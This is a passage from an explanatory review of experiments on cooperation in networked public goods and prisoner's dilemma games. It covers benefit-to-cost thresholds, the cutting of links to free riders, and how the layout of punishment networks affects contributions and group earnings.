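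The threshold matches the one theorists derived for death-birth copying. In this game, it is also the point at which the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. With two neighbours and b/c = 4, a cooperator pays 20 points and receives 40 from each cooperating neighbour. With six neighbours and the same ratio, a cooperator pays 60 points and needs at least two cooperating neighbours to profit.

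According to Rand and colleagues, most earlier experiments found no increase in cooperation from fixed networks because the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was too low. Besides the studies already described, their comparison includes experiments by Arne Traulsen and colleagues (2010), by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel (2007), and from *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, in which cooperation on a lattice fell to a low level but did not disappear. Where payoffs did not reduce to a benefit and a cost, Rand and colleagues calculated an equivalent ratio.

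| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours (k) | Is b/c above k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No |
| *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | Only with 4 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, network with hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes |

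The benefit-to-cost ratio in Suri and Watts's game looks too low for the network to help cooperation. A contributor lost 0.6 points per point contributed and each of five neighbours gained 0.4, so b/c was 3.33, below the k of five. In a public goods game like theirs, b/c exceeds k only if the marginal return is above 0.5, which is the threshold r = G/2 given earlier for players who each take part in a single group. Weimann and colleagues report that small-group experiments typically use a marginal return of around 0.4, so the same networks might have helped cooperation at a somewhat higher return.

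Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it met the theory's condition on both networks. Rand and colleagues note that it used only one group on each network, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. Experimenting breaks up clusters of cooperators. Even in Rand and colleagues' favourable conditions, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time. At that rate, the theory requires a ratio of 4.99 instead of 4 for players with four neighbours. The lattice experiment's ratio was 5.67, which left little room for extra experimentation. Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants how payoffs were calculated, so their participants probably experimented more too. These explanations are plausible, but Rand and colleagues proposed them after the results were known and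 did not test them on a lattice.

### Do people copy higher earners?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that participants responded to their neighbours' actions and not to their payoffs. People were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and if they had cooperated themselves, a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled such players alongside unconditional cooperators and defectors. In the model, very different networks produced the same level of cooperation as a well-mixed population.

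Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people who played on square lattices. Players kept their positions in fifteen groups and changed them after every interaction in ten. People changed strategies in a consistent way in both settings, but this did not promote cooperation on the fixed lattice.

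In Suri and Watts's experiments, participants saw what their neighbours contributed but not what those neighbours earned, which also depended on people the participants could not see. Participants therefore could not copy higher earners, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if players knew who earned the most, as models of copying assume.

Rand and colleagues showed participants what their neighbours earned, and suggest that this may have led people to focus on payoffs. When b/c was above k, defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators, so copying higher earners would at least not have undermined cooperation. Rand and colleagues also acknowledge that people may instead cooperate as long as it leaves them no worse off than if everyone defected. One cooperating neighbour is enough for that when b/c is above k.

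Reciprocity could produce the same threshold. If b/c is above k, a player on a fixed ring profits from cooperating even if this persuades only one neighbour to keep cooperating. Reshuffling both removes this incentive and breaks up clusters. Rand and colleagues argue that repeated contact cannot explain their results, because cooperation declined among fixed neighbours when b/c was lower. But reciprocity would also have been less profitable in those games. The experiments show that fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation when its benefits are high enough, but they do not show that people copied higher earners.

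### Leaving free riders behind

On a fixed network, people who respond to a free rider by contributing less also harm neighbours who contribute. If they can cut the link instead, they exclude the free rider without harming anyone else. In a donation game, a cooperator loses nothing by cutting the link to a defector, because they no longer help someone who gives nothing in return. Unlike imposing a fine, cutting the link does not leave them worse off than others who do nothing.

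In 2011, David Rand and colleagues tested cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2 on random networks where people had 3.25 neighbours on average. Cooperation was no higher with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, but it increased when people could make and break links. Rand and colleagues' later paper cites two more experiments in which changing networks promoted cooperation. In one, the equivalent ratio was 2.2 and players on the fixed networks had five neighbours. Choosing partners therefore increased cooperation at ratios well below those at which fixed networks did.

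In a public goods game, the remaining members' gain from excluding someone depends on the good. Suppose four players contribute one unit each, a fifth free rides, and r = 3. Each contributor earns 1.4. If they exclude the free rider and r stays the same, they divide the pot among four and earn 2 each. If the marginal return stays at 0.6 instead, as with street lighting, they still earn 1.4, and exclusion helps them only if it persuades the free rider to contribute. With clean air, nobody can exclude the free rider at all.

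People can still respond selectively if they also interact in pairs. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game. After each round, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. They cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the public good. Low contributors then contributed more to the public good if both neighbours had defected against them. Each person had to keep track of only two others, and withholding help cost nothing.

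In *Co-Evolution of Complex Network Public Goods Game under the Edges Rules*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) modelled links and strategies that change together. They started with 1,000 simulated players, who each had four neighbours and formed groups with all of them. Players copied one another by pairwise comparison with little noise. If the combined payoff that two players received from their link was negative, the chance that they would cut it was about 15% after one such round and more than 50% after two in a row. Isolated players who chose to cooperate had a 50% chance of rejoining the network, and successful cooperators could form new links with other cooperators until the total number of links returned to its starting level.

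At r = 2, about 68% of players ended up cooperating when links could change. On a fixed network, cooperation began only when r approached the number of neighbours. Much of this difference comes from the rules, which let only cooperators gain new links or rejoin the network after becoming isolated. Losing neighbours also makes groups smaller, which weakens the dilemma. But players still had about 3.5 neighbours on average, so contributing probably remained a sacrifice for most of them.

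Changing links can also create hubs, which are players with many more links than others. *Coevolving agent strategies and network topology for the public goods games* (2011) models players who leave unproductive groups for productive ones, and attributes the high level of cooperation to the uneven networks that result. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, which uses two-player games, likewise found that hubs formed whenever players could adjust their links at all. Hubs help cooperation in these models because other players copy those who earn the most. Excluding defectors can work without such copying, since conditional cooperators contribute more once they are surrounded by other contributors. This may be why changing networks have helped cooperation in experiments at returns where fixed networks did not.

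## What people do when they can punish along network links

Cutting links to free riders works only where people can choose their partners. Colleagues, or villagers who share an irrigation canal, often cannot, but they may still be able to penalise one another. In experiments, people pay to fine free riders even when they gain nothing by it, and contributions usually rise. The group is much less certain to end up richer, because fines destroy money. Both contributions and group earnings depend partly on who can punish whom.

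### When everyone can punish everyone

In an experiment reported in 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let participants in a public goods game pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Purely self-interested players would not punish in the last round, because it would be too late to change anyone's behaviour. Expecting no punishment, they would contribute nothing in that round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The participants punished anyway, and contributions rose. Even people whose groups changed from round to round contributed 58% of their money, according to *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010).

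In their 2002 experiment, Fehr and Gächter made sure no two people met more than once, so punishers could not benefit from their targets' later contributions. People still punished, which is why researchers often call such punishment altruistic.

Punishment raises a group's total earnings only if it increases contributions substantially. The fine is usually three times what the punisher spends, so the group loses four units for each unit spent on punishing. If four players each receive 0.4 from every unit contributed, an extra unit of contributions adds only 0.6 to the group's earnings. Each unit spent on punishing must therefore lead to almost seven extra units of contributions to make up for the loss.

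Gächter and colleagues (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment made groups better off in the long run. Caisl (2013), in *Fragmented Networks and Sustainable Cooperation in Public Good Experiments*, points out that such findings usually rest on the assumption that everyone can see and punish everyone else.

People also punish contributors, which is called antisocial punishment. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the public goods game in 16 locations around the world in 2008. As Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2018) summarise the result in *The Vertical Cooperative*, the more antisocial punishment there was, the less punishment improved welfare.

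Contributions also depend on how much a fine costs the punisher and the target. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, reanalysed data from Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl, who varied both amounts. Contributions were significantly higher when a punisher could spend one unit to take three from the target than when fines were weaker or more expensive, or when nobody could punish.

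In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) tested whether punishment still works when people can see only some of their group. The 735 participants played in groups of five or ten, whose members changed every round. Depending on the version, each person could see and punish all the other members, half of them, only one, or nobody. Larger groups contributed at least as much as smaller ones, although people in them spent less on punishing, perhaps because each left it to others. People contributed about as much when they could punish half of the others as when they could punish all of them. When they could punish only one person, they contributed no more than when they could not punish anyone.

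### Eight networks of four people

Carpenter counted how many people each member could punish. The experiment by Carpenter and colleagues also varied how the links were arranged. The 264 participants, students at New York University and Berkeley, played in groups of four. They received 25 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member (r = 1.6). Everyone then learned the group's total contribution, but they could see and punish only the people their links pointed to. Taking a token from someone cost half a token. The computer reshuffled the groups after each of the 15 rounds, but people kept the same position in the network.

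Some links ran one way. On a one-way circle, A could punish B, B could punish C, C could punish D, and D could punish A. Carpenter and colleagues call a network connected if a chain of links leads from every player to every other. The first four networks in the table are connected and the last four are not.

| Network | People | Share contributed | Full free riders punished | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
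|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16 | 56% | 48% | 31.6 | 1.8 |
| One-way circle | 16 | 60% | 69% | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| Two-way circle | 20 | 55% | 42% | 28.6 | 4.6 |
| Star (hub and leaves can punish each other) | 36 | 51% | 47% | 30.7 | 2.0 |
| Prison guard (one player can punish the other three) | 68 | 33% | 37% | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| One-way line | 64 | 25% | 25% | 27.6 | 1.2 |
| One-way triangle and an isolated player | 16 | 38% | 51% | 28.1 | 2.6 |
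| Two-way triangle and an isolated player | 28 | 45% | 18% | 30.4 | 1.4 |

Without punishment, the average payoff would be 25 if nobody contributed and 40 if everyone contributed everything. The last column is the gap between the payoff that contributions alone would have produced and the payoff people received. It includes the fines and the cost of imposing them.

People contributed more on every connected network than on any disconnected one. After allowing for differences between individuals and rounds, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the difference at about five tokens out of 25. However, each disconnected network had a player whom nobody could punish, and the connected networks had none, so the experiment cannot show whether being connected matters in itself or whether it is enough that every player can be punished by someone.

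The complete network did not clearly produce higher contributions than the other connected ones. Its contributions were slightly higher than those on the two-way circle and the star, but neither gap held up once Carpenter and colleagues allowed for individual differences. This is weak evidence that the networks are equally good, because only 16 people played on the complete network and they influenced one another's decisions as the computer kept regrouping them.

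The complete network had the highest average payoff because its members lost little to punishment. They punished full free riders about as often as people on the two-way circle and the star did, but took fewer tokens each time. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that punishers who cannot talk to each other hold back because they have to guess how much the others will take. On the one-way circle, only one person could punish each free rider, and that person usually did. Punishment used up 44% of the gains from contributions there, and more than half on the two-way circle.

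A related experiment found the opposite ranking of payoffs. In *Monitoring and punishment networks in an experimental common pool resource dilemma*, Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2020) had 172 people draw on a shared resource, where cooperating meant taking less. As in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, people could see and punish only those they were linked to, and the groups changed every round. People took similar amounts on the complete network and on both circles. But they punished more on the complete network, where they had more opportunities to do so, and this made both circles more efficient. Having several potential punishers can therefore lead each of them to punish less, but it can also increase the total amount of punishment.

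### Looking beyond one's neighbours

Carpenter and colleagues also compared people in identical positions on different networks. Players who could punish exactly one person, and whom exactly one person could punish, contributed very different amounts:

| Position with one link out and one link in | Share contributed |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the one-way circle | 60% |
| Leaf of the star | 49% |
| Member of the one-way triangle | 38% |
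| Middle of the one-way line | 27% |

Players in the line could each see at most one other person's contribution, but they all knew the shape of the network and the group's total. The player at the head of the line, whom nobody could punish, gave only 20%. If the players behind gave less in response to the low total, as conditional cooperators do, this one player would have lowered the contributions even of people who never saw what that player gave. Overall, people contributed more when more players could punish them, but the number of players they could punish made no difference.

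The contributions of isolated players are harder to explain. The isolated player next to the one-way triangle could not be punished but gave 37%, almost the same as the three people in the triangle. Isolated players next to the two-way triangle also gave about as much as the players in it. Carpenter and colleagues think the connected players gave less because they knew that one member had no incentive to contribute. If so, the connected players were reacting to free riding that mostly did not happen. But only 11 people in the experiment were isolated.

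### When everyone can see but not everyone can punish

In *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games*, Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) studied 84 groups of four in the United States and Britain, each of which stayed together for 20 rounds. Everyone saw what every other member contributed and whom they punished, but the network limited who could punish whom. Each person could contribute up to ten tokens per round, with a marginal return of 0.4. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and at first people could spend no more than two on any one target.

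| Who can punish whom | Groups | Share contributed | Tokens spent on punishing per group | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 31% | – | 71.5 |
| Everyone can punish everyone | 17 | 65% | 2.5 | 69.5 |
| Two separate pairs | 14 | 37% | 1.2 | 68.4 |
| Three can punish each other, the fourth is exempt | 15 | 50% | 2.3 | 66.8 |
| Two separate pairs, higher limit | 12 | 42% | 1.7 | 67.3 |
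| Three and an exempt fourth, higher limit | 11 | 59% | 1.7 | 71.3 |

Full punishment rights doubled contributions, but groups that had them earned no more than groups without punishment. The extra contributions were worth about 8 tokens per group per round, while punishment destroyed about 10.

Pairs contributed hardly more than groups without punishment. Low fines could be part of the reason. Somebody who kept all ten tokens gained six, and their partner could take back at most six. Leibbrandt and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with a limit of six tokens per target, so that a free rider in a pair could lose 18, as on the complete network. Contributions rose only from 37% to 42%, not a significant change, so the arrangement of links mattered more than the size of the possible fine.

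Revenge may explain why punishment worked so badly in pairs. Leibbrandt and colleagues found that people tended to punish those who had punished them in the previous round, regardless of how much those people contributed. In a pair, only one person can punish a free rider, and the free rider can take revenge only on that person. After being fined, people in pairs contributed slightly less under the lower limit and slightly more under the higher one.

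### Seeing, punishing or both?

Incomplete networks lowered contributions in Leibbrandt and colleagues' experiment, but not clearly in Carpenter and colleagues'. The two experiments mostly compared different networks, so the information that people had may not explain the different results. Both of Leibbrandt and colleagues' incomplete networks are disconnected by Carpenter and colleagues' definition, and both studies found lower contributions on disconnected networks.

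Both experiments included a network in which three people could all punish each other and a fourth had no links to them. People on this network contributed 45% with restricted information, compared with 56% on the complete network. When everyone could see everything, the figures were 50% and 65%. The shortfall is about a fifth in both cases, though neither difference is statistically reliable. On this network, at least, restricting what people could see does not seem to have affected total contributions much.

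Visibility may have affected who gave less. Where everyone could see everything, the exempt player contributed 3.9 of ten tokens on average, while the other three gave 5.9 each, not significantly less than the 6.5 that people gave on the complete network. These averages include the groups with the higher limit. Where the exempt player was out of sight, all four gave similar amounts. Perhaps people respond to what an exempt player does if they can see it, and otherwise to what they suspect the player is doing, though no treatment tested this directly.

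Fatas and colleagues provide a better test of whether information explains the disagreement, because their links limited both whom people could see and whom they could punish, as Carpenter and colleagues' did. They used four connected networks of four people with two-way links: the complete network, a circle, a line and a star. The same groups played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. The star did as well as the complete network, but the circle and the line did worse.

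| Experiment | Links restrict | Groups | Contributions compared with the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | Seeing and punishing | Reshuffled | Similar if people can punish half of the others, lower if they can punish only one |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Seeing and punishing | Reshuffled | Similar on the circles and the star, lower on the line and with a prison guard |
| Fatas and colleagues | Seeing and punishing | Fixed | Similar on the star, lower on the circle and the line |
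| Leibbrandt and colleagues | Punishing only | Fixed | Lower in pairs, possibly lower with an exempt player |

The two-way circle therefore gave different results even though the links restricted the same things. Fatas and colleagues attribute this to their stable groups, which is plausible because reshuffling groups makes it hard to take revenge on a particular person. Their participants had also played 20 rounds together without punishment beforehand, which may have left some groups with grudges or low expectations.

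Group stability cannot explain every disagreement, though. On a one-way circle, each person can punish one other. Carpenter found that contributions on this network were no higher than without punishment, while in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment the one-way circle had the highest contributions. Both experiments reshuffled the groups, and in both, links limited whom people could see and punish. Group size may explain the difference, since Carpenter's groups had five or ten members instead of four, so each person could see a smaller part of the group. The difference may also be due to chance, since the later result comes from 16 people.

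None of these four experiments restricted only what participants could see, or tested the same network both with and without full information. Running these tests with both fixed and reshuffled groups would show how much each restriction matters.

### Retaliation and responsibility

Boosey and Isaac (2016), in *Asymmetric network monitoring and punishment in public goods experiments*, show how retaliation can protect a free rider. They compared an asymmetric network, in which only one other player could punish a particular player, with the complete network and a circle. Average contributions were significantly lower on the asymmetric network, entirely because of that player.

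Boosey and Isaac found that people did not punish more severely when nobody else could do it. The player with only one potential punisher retaliated more often than anyone else, which deterred the punisher from imposing larger fines. Having fewer potential punishers therefore reduces the fines a free rider can expect and makes it easier to intimidate those who remain.

On the star, the hub can punish the three leaves, and each leaf can punish the hub. Fatas and colleagues found that hubs contributed more after leaves fined them, rather than retaliating, and directed their own fines at free riders. Leaves also contributed more after being fined. People in the middle of the line and people on the complete network did retaliate. The experimenters assigned positions at random, so the position itself must have changed how people behaved. A star also needs only three links, compared with six for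 the complete network.

In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, hubs punished more than people on the complete network, who could also punish three others, and earned about four tokens less per round. Everyone in a group shared a single pot, so the hub could punish more people than the other members could but had no extra income, unlike the rich hubs of the scale-free models.

Giving one person sole responsibility for punishment produced low contributions in the prison-guard network. In 2009, though, Rick O'Gorman and colleagues found that a single punisher could sustain contributions about as well as the complete network and leave the group better off. Groups changed every round in both experiments, but O'Gorman and colleagues picked a new punisher at random each round, while Carpenter and colleagues' guards kept the role throughout. A punisher who will probably be an ordinary member next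 round may use the power more responsibly, or the others may accept it more readily.

### Punishment and the benefits of fixed neighbours

Fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation when its benefits are high enough, and punishment helps further in simulations on lattices. But in 2018, Xuelong Li and colleagues found that punishment reduced the benefit of a fixed network when people played a two-player dilemma with several neighbours. Cooperators clustered less and people earned less per round, particularly when they had more neighbours.

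Punishment may do the most harm when punishers cannot choose their targets. Dewey, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, studied 719 people on changing networks, with about six neighbours each. In every round, people could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100, pay the same to take 100 from each, or do nothing. Punishing therefore took points from cooperating neighbours as well as free riders.

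People punished in only 562 of 9,776 decisions. In 307 of these cases, fewer than half of the punisher's neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, which fits an attempt to discipline free riders. But in 286 cases the punisher was poorer than the neighbours on average, and in 149 a neighbour had just punished. These categories overlap. Punishing can reflect envy, revenge or imitation as well as a wish to raise contributions. People took an average of 7.0 seconds to choose punishment and 5.3 to choose cooperation. Every version of the game included punishment, so the experiment does not show whether people would have cooperated more without it.

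Bond asked whether punishment helps generosity spread from person to person. He used data from Egas and Riedl on 846 people who played in groups of three and never met the same person twice. The network consists of chains of past encounters. If A played with B, and B later played with C, then A could influence C through B.

In all five versions of the game, people gave slightly more after playing with someone generous. Each extra unit a group member gave was associated with a person giving 0.11 to 0.16 units more in the next round. When punishment was cheap and strong, Bond found that the association extended across three steps, where each extra unit was associated with 0.08 more. When fines were weak or there was no punishment, the association did not extend beyond one step. Punishing did not spread in any version.

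The effect Bond reports should fade much faster with each step, as should the one Fowler and Christakis claimed earlier. If each person passes on at most 0.16 of an increase, at most 0.004 should remain after three steps, a twentieth of what Bond reports. The estimate for two steps, 0.05, was also smaller than the one for three steps and only marginally significant. If people in some sessions were more generous than people in others, those in the same session would resemble each other at any distance, even without influencing each other.

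### Punishment in 360 versions of the game

Most of these experiments vary one or two features and hold the rest constant, which makes it hard to say when punishment leaves a group better off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, in pairs that differed only in whether people could punish. Groups had 2 to 20 members, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and the marginal return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Other features included the cost and strength of fines, whether people could chat, and whether they could also reward each other.

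The researchers tested 320 versions of the game once each to look for patterns, then ran 40 new versions 8 to 12 times each to check those patterns. To compare games with different returns, they measured efficiency on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
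| Share contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but lowered average efficiency, although the drop in the second wave was not quite statistically significant. If nobody punished or rewarded anyone, efficiency would equal the share contributed. The second wave's figures therefore suggest that punishment used up about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation, while the extra contributions added only about 8%. Even without punishment, people contributed far more than the 31% in Leibbrandt and colleagues' groups, so punishment had less room to raise contributions.

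Punishment's effect on efficiency varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, it ranged from a 44% reduction to a 43% improvement across clusters of similar games. In the more precise second wave, it ranged from a 44% reduction (0.72 to 0.40) to a 29% improvement (0.63 to 0.81). The true range is probably narrower, because the most extreme results in any set of experiments are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between the games account for little more than a third of the variation in the measured effects.

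They then trained statistical models to predict the effect of punishment in games the models had not seen, and the models did better than both laypeople and experts. The most useful feature for prediction was whether people could communicate, followed by whether their money started in the common pot or in their private account, and whether they could contribute any amount or only all or nothing. The number of rounds, whether people could see each other's earnings, and whether they could give rewards also mattered.

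The effects of most of these features depended on other features. For instance, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether people could talk. Gächter and colleagues' finding that punishment benefits groups in the long run may therefore apply more strongly to some groups than to others.

The 14 features did not include the shape of the network, so the experiment cannot show how much shape matters compared with communication or the length of the game. The network experiments varied the shape but not these other features. Carpenter and colleagues, for example, told participants to remain silent. They suspect that punishers on the complete network held back because they could not agree on who should punish and how much. If so, letting people talk could change which networks work best.
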